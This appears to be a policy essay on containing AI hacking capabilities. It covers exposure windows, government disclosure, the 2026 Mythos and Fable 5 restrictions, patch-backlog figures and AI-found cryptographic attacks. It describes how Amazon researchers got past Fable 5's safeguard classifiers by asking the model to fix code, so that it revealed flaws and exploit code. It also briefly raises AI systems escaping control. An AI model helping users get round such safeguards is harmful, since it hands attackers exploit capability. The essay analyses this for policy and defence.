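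Employees are another source of information, if the law protects them. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. The state's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report violations of the law. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model like Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal, so an engineer outside the safety team who reported such a plan might have had no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even if nobody had broken a law.

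*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that security agencies seldom tell private companies what they know about adversaries' methods. It proposes a programme for sharing this information with AI companies, like one that already exists for cybersecurity risks. It also calls for governments to test models' safeguards, since much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. A company may therefore lack the information to judge whether its model's answers would help someone build such a weapon.

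In December 2026, the US government acted on disclosures from AI companies without restricting any model. Several companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some encryption systems. The National Security Agency then urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat at the time. Acting this early is right when defences take a long time to put in place, because waiting for an immediate threat would mean starting years too late.

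Binding every developer is the hardest of the four to do fully. Companies that agree to delay their products may fear breaking competition law, and a state can remove that obstacle to voluntary agreements inside its own country. Winter and Bullock suggest official guidance or exemptions for sharing safety information, and a government could extend these to agreed delays. But national law does not bind a developer abroad. If one of the four rivals is foreign and refuses to join the agreement, it will arrive first a quarter of the time, and in those cases the agreement gains nothing.

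### Speeding up the defence or slowing the spread

People who agree that the exposure is too long still disagree about how to shorten it. Toner, like Bernardi and colleagues, puts most weight on shortening the defence time, while Hendrycks and colleagues put more on lengthening the window.

Toner expects permanent controls on AI to become more invasive and less effective at the same time. She illustrates this by imagining a world in which a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch the few places that held large amounts, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

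She does not object to short delays. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want only to delay open releases by a year or two, protect better against theft, and give defenders a head start. These measures are close to the staged access in the four-rival case, and she agrees with most of them.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They trace the harm from a capability's development, through its spread and use, to the first damage and its wider consequences. Society can adapt at three points. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the consequences. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include international agreements to pursue cyberterrorists (avoidance), AI tools that find and patch flaws (defence),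 and drills for restarting the power grid (remedy).

The exposure calculation captures only the second of these directly. Avoidance and remedy leave the number of months unchanged but reduce the harm in each. If backup systems halve the damage from every attack on a hospital, they do as much good as halving the exposure, and they keep working when an attacker uses a flaw nobody knew about.

Their paper is more useful for generating options than for choosing among them, since it does not assess the merits of its examples. It also acknowledges that responses can be slow, because society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. Smoking took decades to bring under control after its dangers were widely understood. A response can stall because people do not share an understanding of the problem, because the responsible institutions lack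 money or skill, or because countries fail to coordinate. A warning to defenders therefore starts the period in which a response is possible, but does not guarantee that anybody will respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders in some fields can ever catch up. Defenders have to fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. They call the time that software stays unrepaired "patch lag", and in critical infrastructure it can last years or decades. Some of these systems have to run without interruption, some depend on old software to work together, and some came from companies that no longer exist. A browser that updates often is much easier to protect. In biology, the pathogen also copies itself while researchers look for a cure.

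They conclude that states should limit the spread of technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They propose three kinds of control:

1. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, require notice of every resale and send inspectors to check that the chips are where the owner says. Software on the chips could report their location and disable them if somebody moved them without permission.
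2. Laboratories would protect model weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of models as skilled as an expert virologist.
3. Companies would build safeguards into their models and verify the identity of users who want dangerous but legitimate abilities, such as virologists. Developers would be partly liable by default if someone used their model to do great harm.

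Patch lag is good evidence that some defence times are very long, but it doesn't show that controls can make the window equally long. Suppose a water company needs ten years to replace its control systems. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year, a model that cost $1 billion to train at the start will cost about $17,000 by the end. Officials would have to track computing power that a small business could afford, which is the problem Toner describes. For equipment that nobody can patch in time, isolating it from the internet and preparing manual backups would do more good than a few extra months of containment.

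The case for slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities is much stronger in biology. If an engineered disease could kill millions, even two more months to prepare might be very valuable, and there may be no quick way to reduce the time needed to build defences. Liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which safeguards work best, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and a small laboratory could not pay for a catastrophe.

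Hendrycks and colleagues also propose deterrence, in which states would threaten to sabotage any rival state's AI project that seemed to be heading for dominance or a loss of control. The steps range from spying, through covert interference with training, to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. This strategy is for dealing with other great powers, and it would do little to lengthen the window for a hacking capability, because a gang that has downloaded a model's weights has no large project to sabotage.

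### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

Deterrence by sabotage gives governments another reason to leave software insecure. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects, and say that one previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A government that took this advice would want some of the flaws a Mythos-class model finds to stay unpatched.

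In the four-rival case, suppose officials withhold the warning for two months while their spies decide which flaws to keep secret. The faster defence still takes 5 months, but it now ends in month 7, two months after the window closes, so the state loses part of what it gained by acting. If it keeps some flaws secret permanently, users of the affected software stay exposed until someone else finds and repairs the flaws.

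A holder can prevent much of this by warning the software maker at the same time as the government. Officials then cannot delay the repair by keeping quiet, but they can still test the model and help operators install the patch. This works less well for a weakness in an encryption method that thousands of products share, because there is no single maker to tell and a wide warning might reveal how to exploit the weakness. In that case, the public has to rely on rules that separate the officials who defend networks from those who attack them, and on an independent reviewer who checks that officials pass warnings on.

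### Preparing before anything has happened

The four-rival case also assumed that the government was ready on the first day. If it needed three months to hire engineers and agree terms with the developers, the window would close before it acted. By then, defenders would have done three eighths of the work at their usual pace. Finishing the rest at the faster pace would leave an exposure of about 3.1 months instead of zero, so the delay would remove most of the benefit.

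Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare early but regulate late. Their argument rests on four assumptions: AI might bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, nobody knows which benefits and dangers it will bring, a technology this important to the military will need some government oversight, and the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. A reader who doubts the first assumption can still accept the case for preparation, since a model only somewhat better at hacking than today's would be enough to leave systems exposed to attack for several months.

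A government could prepare by keeping a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency and by writing rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. It should also let a regulator update the definition of the models that a law covers. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A rule that takes effect when any model passes a capability test would cover such cheaply trained models, including those from small laboratories. Governments have sometimes acted early. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US research agencies that paid to strengthen infrastructure before tools that find software flaws had spread.

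Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing, the remaining 5% justifies the cost because so much is at stake. This argument is a weak guide to policy, since it supports any measure with a small chance of helping and gives no way to choose among them. Skilled people are also scarcer than money. The better argument for their proposals is that most are cheap and would be useful for many different dangers.

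One objection is that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and rely on elected politicians to oversee the agency. They also left broader emergency powers out of their recommendations because governments can abuse them. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They acknowledge that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, and that nobody has solved this problem. In the four-rival case, the state needs some binding power unless all five developers cooperate. A law could at least end each restriction once defenders have finished dealing with the exposure that justified it.

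The leading company could also capture the process. It knows most about the capability, so officials depend on it for the facts. It can exaggerate the danger or the time defenders need if it wants rules that hold its rivals back, or understate them if it wants to be left alone. Officials can protect themselves by getting each estimate from someone else. Software maintainers and infrastructure operators know best how long repairs will take, and tests of several developers' models show how close the rivals are. Any staged access should have a fixed end date and the same terms for every developer, or the leader could use it to sign up the best customers first. Winter and Bullock observe that leading companies publicly support more government testing and that some have asked for audits. That support may be sincere, but large companies can also afford the paperwork more easily than smaller competitors.

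### Why the government should be told even when it need not act

Clymer and colleagues' call for rapid disclosure to governments concerns risks from AI-accelerated research, and came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. When they wrote, in April 2025, the US and UK institutes examined models only before public release and could not track the models that companies used internally. They suggest testing those internal models continuously and interviewing or surveying technical staff. They add that governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly where this is clearly critical to safety.

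One proposed definition of a catastrophic capability sets the bar very high, at disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. A model that can break into thousands of badly defended companies might fall below it. For such a model, the exposure calculation suggests a lower bar: a developer should report a capability whenever defenders might plausibly need longer than the window lasts.

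This includes the one-rival case, where the rival has a 49% chance of arriving before the defenders finish, even though the average window is comfortably longer than the defence time. The holder cannot tell whether its rival is one month away or twenty, but a government that receives reports from both can. If two laboratories make the same discovery and each believes it is alone, only someone who hears from both knows that the window now depends on two sets of safeguards.

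Early information also makes a crude response less likely. A government that first learns of a capability from the news has little time to test the model or ask how a narrower restriction would work. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to need a less heavy-handed response in an emergency.

The comparison of times also leaves out the danger from the holder, which exists even when no rival is close. Toner has less confidence in adaptation against AI systems that escape control, because people have no experience with that kind of problem. An exposure of zero is therefore no evidence that the model is safe inside the laboratory. Officials need reports on internal use to judge that separately.

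Telling the government is also risky, because reports can leak and officials may want to keep flaws secret so they can exploit them. A first report can reduce these risks by describing what the model can do, which systems are at risk and when the holder discovered the capability, while leaving out working attack code and the steps of any mathematical method. A few officials may later need to see more to check the claim. In the one-rival case, officials might then only confirm that repairs are on schedule and repeat the estimate whenever the rival trains a new model.

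## The restricted Mythos and Fable models, April to July 2026

The Mythos models let us compare a window with a defence time using real dates and counts. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within a few months. Giving defenders the model first could therefore reduce the exposure but not remove it.

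The head start began before the announcement, because many partners had already used the model for several weeks. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Several maintain software that many other organisations run, so one repair can protect millions of users. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and change.

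### The first government reactions

In April, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank executives over the risks from Mythos Preview. A warning like this takes little effort, and it starts the usable window for banks that have no access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and White House offices from about late April.

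Ball described the White House's refusal in May to allow a wider release to infrastructure providers. That decision is harder to judge. Power and water companies are among the slowest to repair their systems, so they have the most to gain from an early start. But each new partner adds another way for the capability to leak, and outsiders had gained access through a contractor on the first day.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than the project's roughly 200 partners.

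### Why patching became the bottleneck

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Mozilla could repair its own code. In open-source software, where Anthropic ran the search itself, each flaw has to go through several more steps:

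1. The model reports a possible flaw.
2. An outside security firm, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces it and rates its severity.
3. Someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers.
4. The maintainers design, test and release a patch.
5. Users install it.

Mythos Preview made the first step much faster, but people still had to do most of the rest. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people.

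The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026), which also includes flaws that Anthropic's other models found.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
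| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to deal with the reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

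Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average is consistent with the backlog because it leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. It also covers only the time until a patch is released, and users may install the patch much later.

Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws faster because they do not have to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report. In three weeks, customers of a security tool built on Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

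Once maintainers have more reports than they can handle, finding more flaws does little to shorten the defence time. At that point, a government can help more by paying for engineers to check reports and write patches. Anthropic had reached a similar view by 2 June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

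### Disputes over the results

The low number of patches attracted criticism early on. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The experiments with small models partly support him on finding flaws, but not on turning them into working attacks.

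Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, published the most detailed outside check in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In September, he compared the totals on Anthropic's dashboard with the company's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed.

Claude also rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Similarly, in Anthropic's own May figures, reviewers confirmed the rating for 62% of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. If the partners' ratings were inflated to a similar degree, fewer than 10,000 of their flaws were actually high or critical.

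By November, the gap between the two counts had grown. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, for a total of 217. Anthropic's dashboard added 208 over roughly the same period. Officials should not treat either count as exact until someone reconciles them.

But the critics' headline figure is also misleading. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported Garrity's finding that the project had led to only 217 fixes. That is about 0.6% of the 37,966 possible flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of them to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners made to their own software.

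CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches so far, equal to about 7% of the total. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger. Outsiders cannot check this, but even by Anthropic's figures, most of the flaws had no patch months after they were discovered.

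So far, there is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. In August, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of flaws attackers exploited was not growing from year to year, even though reports of new flaws had risen sharply. This might mean that containment worked, that attackers already had all the flaws they needed, or that defenders had not yet noticed the attacks.

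Even if Mythos stays contained, another model may find a flaw before it is patched. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic said it was seeing more of these independent discoveries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). From January 2027, Anthropic would publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90.

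A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers can learn about the flaw from the publication. Anthropic already had reports of serious flaws that had been open for more than 90 days. It plans to agree on longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is slow to update, where a fixed 30-day deadline would probably expose many users.

### The release of Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

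On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Until then, an attacker who wanted to use the most dangerous hacking skills of Anthropic's models had to get an approved account. After the release, anyone with an ordinary account could try to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

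The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately made them block many harmless requests too, so a trick that got slightly past them would usually unlock only harmless tasks.

On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It later said that it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the release. The US government, UK AISI and others had also spent thousands of hours in total helping to test the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Even so, the 2 June statement gave officials reason to be wary.

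At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order.

The legal basis was export control, which normally restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. It can also apply when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States (a "deemed export"). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

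CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Nationality was a poor test of who posed this danger. If Anthropic had been able to check it, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital's security team would have lost access. Export controls are better suited to keeping a technology from foreign governments, and the administration may have chosen them because they were the quickest legal tool available.

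### The reasons for the order

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The best-documented reason is a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

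Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers only what they could already get from other models, and the containment window for that ability had closed before Fable 5 went on sale.

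The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong interest in the result. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had examined its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but that does not confirm that weaker models could do the same tasks.

Other reported reasons have less public evidence. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, described warnings from companies besides Amazon and concern about Glasswing partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A partner's links to China are a reason to investigate or remove it, but they aren't evidence that anyone in China had used the model. They are also a reason to restrict only Mythos 5, which went to partners, since Fable 5 was on general sale.

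Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic later proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily others can learn it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right, but probably high on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. A technique that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little harm even if it is easy to use, so a scale like this should not let ease of use make up for the lack of any new ability. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a government that adopts it should check that the developers have not set the threshold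 for action too high.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick said in a letter that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Ozkan, 2026, *US lifts block on Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*).

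On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a short list of partners that the government had approved, reportedly at the White House's request.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* describes the terms of his letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

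Some defenders had to wait longer for access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign Glasswing partners and the remaining American ones. The expansion of 2 June had deliberately included organisations abroad. Albergotti and Smith reported frustration among US allies.

### What the order gained and cost

The order kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in ordinary programming work. The government also got promises of earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious bypasses, although part of this continued existing cooperation. Lutnick said in Fortune (2026) that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

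There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating later. On 12 June, officials may not have known whether the Amazon technique was a minor gap or the first sign of a much wider one. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had said it lacked sufficient safeguards, and now it was assuring them that its safeguards worked. Anthropic also said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. If the bypass had been universal, waiting several days might have let attackers do damage that a later order could not undo.

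This argument would justify a pause of a few days while someone tested the technique, but it is a weaker justification for a ban of more than two weeks. Testers needed only to repeat the Amazon prompts on weaker models. CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the order, could have done that. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do what the report demonstrated.

The order also seems unlikely to have lengthened the window. GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and the order did not affect Moonshot, which planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within weeks. Withdrawing one developer's model lengthens the window only if the model has a capability that attackers cannot get from another.

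The order also took a tool away from defenders, although the damage was probably limited. US partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days before they lost it, and the first of them began to get it back 14 days later. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so partners should have been able to keep using Mythos Preview. They also already had many flaws to repair. In late May, Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious open-source flaws that it had not yet reported. Teams that used Mythos 5 to write patches lost more than those that used it only to find flaws.

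The National Security Agency also reportedly lost access to Mythos in the shutdown. If so, the order hampered an agency that could have used the model to protect government networks and to judge the danger for itself.

Businesses had built Fable 5 into their products and lost it without notice. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every system that used the model and to prepare for similar orders against other models. A company that expects sudden withdrawals may hesitate to build its defences on the best available model, which would lengthen the defence time well after the ban ended.

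Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticised the lack of a set process for government approval of frontier models. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent process based on law and technical evidence. It also argued that the same standard would stop almost every new frontier model.

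The government's history with Anthropic added to the doubts. In March, the Pentagon labelled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of Anthropic's AI in warfare, and Anthropic sued. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether hostility influenced the June order. But the government also approved the first users of GPT-5.6, so by late June its interest in controlling access was not limited to Anthropic.

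Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement after July. In October, it replaced Glasswing with three levels of vetted access, and it now vets applicants for the least restricted level with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November the latest Mythos model was still available only to vetted organisations, while the public could use the safeguarded Fable version. Vetted users paid about a third of the per-token price charged for Mythos Preview once its free trial credits ran out, which made it cheaper for approved defenders to check more of their code.

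## The cryptographic discoveries disclosed in late 2026

The flaws that Mythos Preview found were mistakes in particular programs, which their maintainers could patch. A weakness in an encryption method is much harder to repair because it affects even the programs that use the method correctly, so the method has to be replaced on every device that relies on it. AI companies reported weaknesses of this kind in July 2026 and again at the end of the year.

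### How the encryption works

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately. Each user has a public key and a private key, which are long numbers. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A phone uses signatures to confirm that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

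The private key stays secret because calculating it from the public key means solving a very hard mathematical problem. For RSA, one of the oldest methods, this means splitting a number of over 600 digits into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but people believe they are because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary machine, could solve both, but none exists yet.

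Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks from quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both schemes are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them efficient. Unstructured lattices are slower but give an attacker less to exploit.

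### The HAWK result

In 2026, NIST was still considering further signature schemes, including HAWK, another lattice scheme, which had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work. According to CyberScoop, the model worked with a human researcher and found a mathematical shortcut that used a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

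Cryptographers express the work an attack takes as a power of two, so lowering the exponent by one halves the work. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for three versions of HAWK:

| Version | Work before | Work after | Practical to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |

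The computation needed to attack the test version fell by a factor of about 67 million. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, says the attack would take a few hours on a single server, and puts the computing cost of obtaining the result at around $100,000. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key sizes, but this would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. They withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

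Nobody depended on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack without putting anyone at risk. If NIST had first made HAWK a standard and manufacturers had built it into their devices, the same 60 hours of work could have forced them to spend years replacing it. This is a good reason to let the strongest models attack new schemes before anyone adopts them.

Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data once both sides share a key. The weakened version had seven rounds of scrambling and the real cipher has at least ten, so the attack did not threaten real data. Claude developed it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to confirm that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. A government that receives such a report may therefore have to decide what to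 do before anyone has finished checking it.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic's next results concerned the mathematical problems underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are already widely used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and that the messaging services Signal and iMessage use it.

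On 30 November, the company published four papers containing results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper describes a quantum-computer attack that is asymptotically faster than earlier attacks, meaning that it takes fewer steps once the problem is large enough. The size at which this happens matters a great deal, as an example with invented formulas shows. Let *n* be the size of each structured part of the lattice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²).

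| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

The new attack is clearly better at the largest size, but it has no realistic chance of working at *n* = 256, the size ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Their stronger versions add more parts of this size instead of using larger parts, so they don't get closer to the sizes where the new attack is better.

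The real attack is also impractical at present. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, examined it before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack's scale "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards.

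Anthropic tried to turn the attack into a practical threat and failed. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, although the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break. Ryan advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing their encryption in a hurry is more likely to expose data than waiting.

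CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices. They run on ordinary computers, offer a slight theoretical gain, and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Work by two competing companies had therefore led to theoretical attacks on the same family of methods. A laboratory that finds a weakness should not assume that others will take long to find it too.

### How Anthropic shared the results

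Anthropic gave the lattice results to several of CIRG's future members on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also sent drafts to the US government. The cryptographers had time to estimate the resources the attack would require, so the public got an outside assessment on the same day as the papers.

CIRG's members come from universities and companies but serve in a personal capacity. CIRG advises on how to disclose a break in an encryption method, tell those affected and prepare for future breaks. When it launched, it had not explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). Like METR's investigators at OpenAI, CIRG can examine a company's unpublished results only if the company shares them.

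One member, Chris Peikert, had asked AI companies on 20 November to let academic cryptographers use their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. CIRG similarly asked for reports of failed attacks. If a strong model spends months attacking RSA and finds nothing, that is useful evidence that RSA is secure. When companies publish only their successes, outsiders can't tell which methods resisted attack and which nobody tested.

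Hints of the discoveries became public during the two weeks of confidential review. On 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories would soon release a major theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking, but that it would not put systems in use in imminent danger. Two days later, an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to CIRG's new website. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis said that the post was not an announcement and that the panel was independent of Anthropic.

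Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, reassured people that the research did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. He later asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", as quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His criticism is fair, because once the rumours spread, Anthropic could have said, without revealing any of the mathematics, that no system in use was at risk.

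### The two official texts of 2 December

Two days after the papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement, and the NSA also issued its own. In both, the agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use.

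| | Joint statement | NSA's own statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Industry and the public | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems |
| Judgement | No "immediate and widespread threat" | A "significant threat", alongside quantum computing |
| Advice | Upgrade "expeditiously" | "Immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods |

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* takes this to mean that the agencies could not agree. But the NSA signed both texts, and they are compatible because a threat can be significant without being immediate, or without affecting most users.

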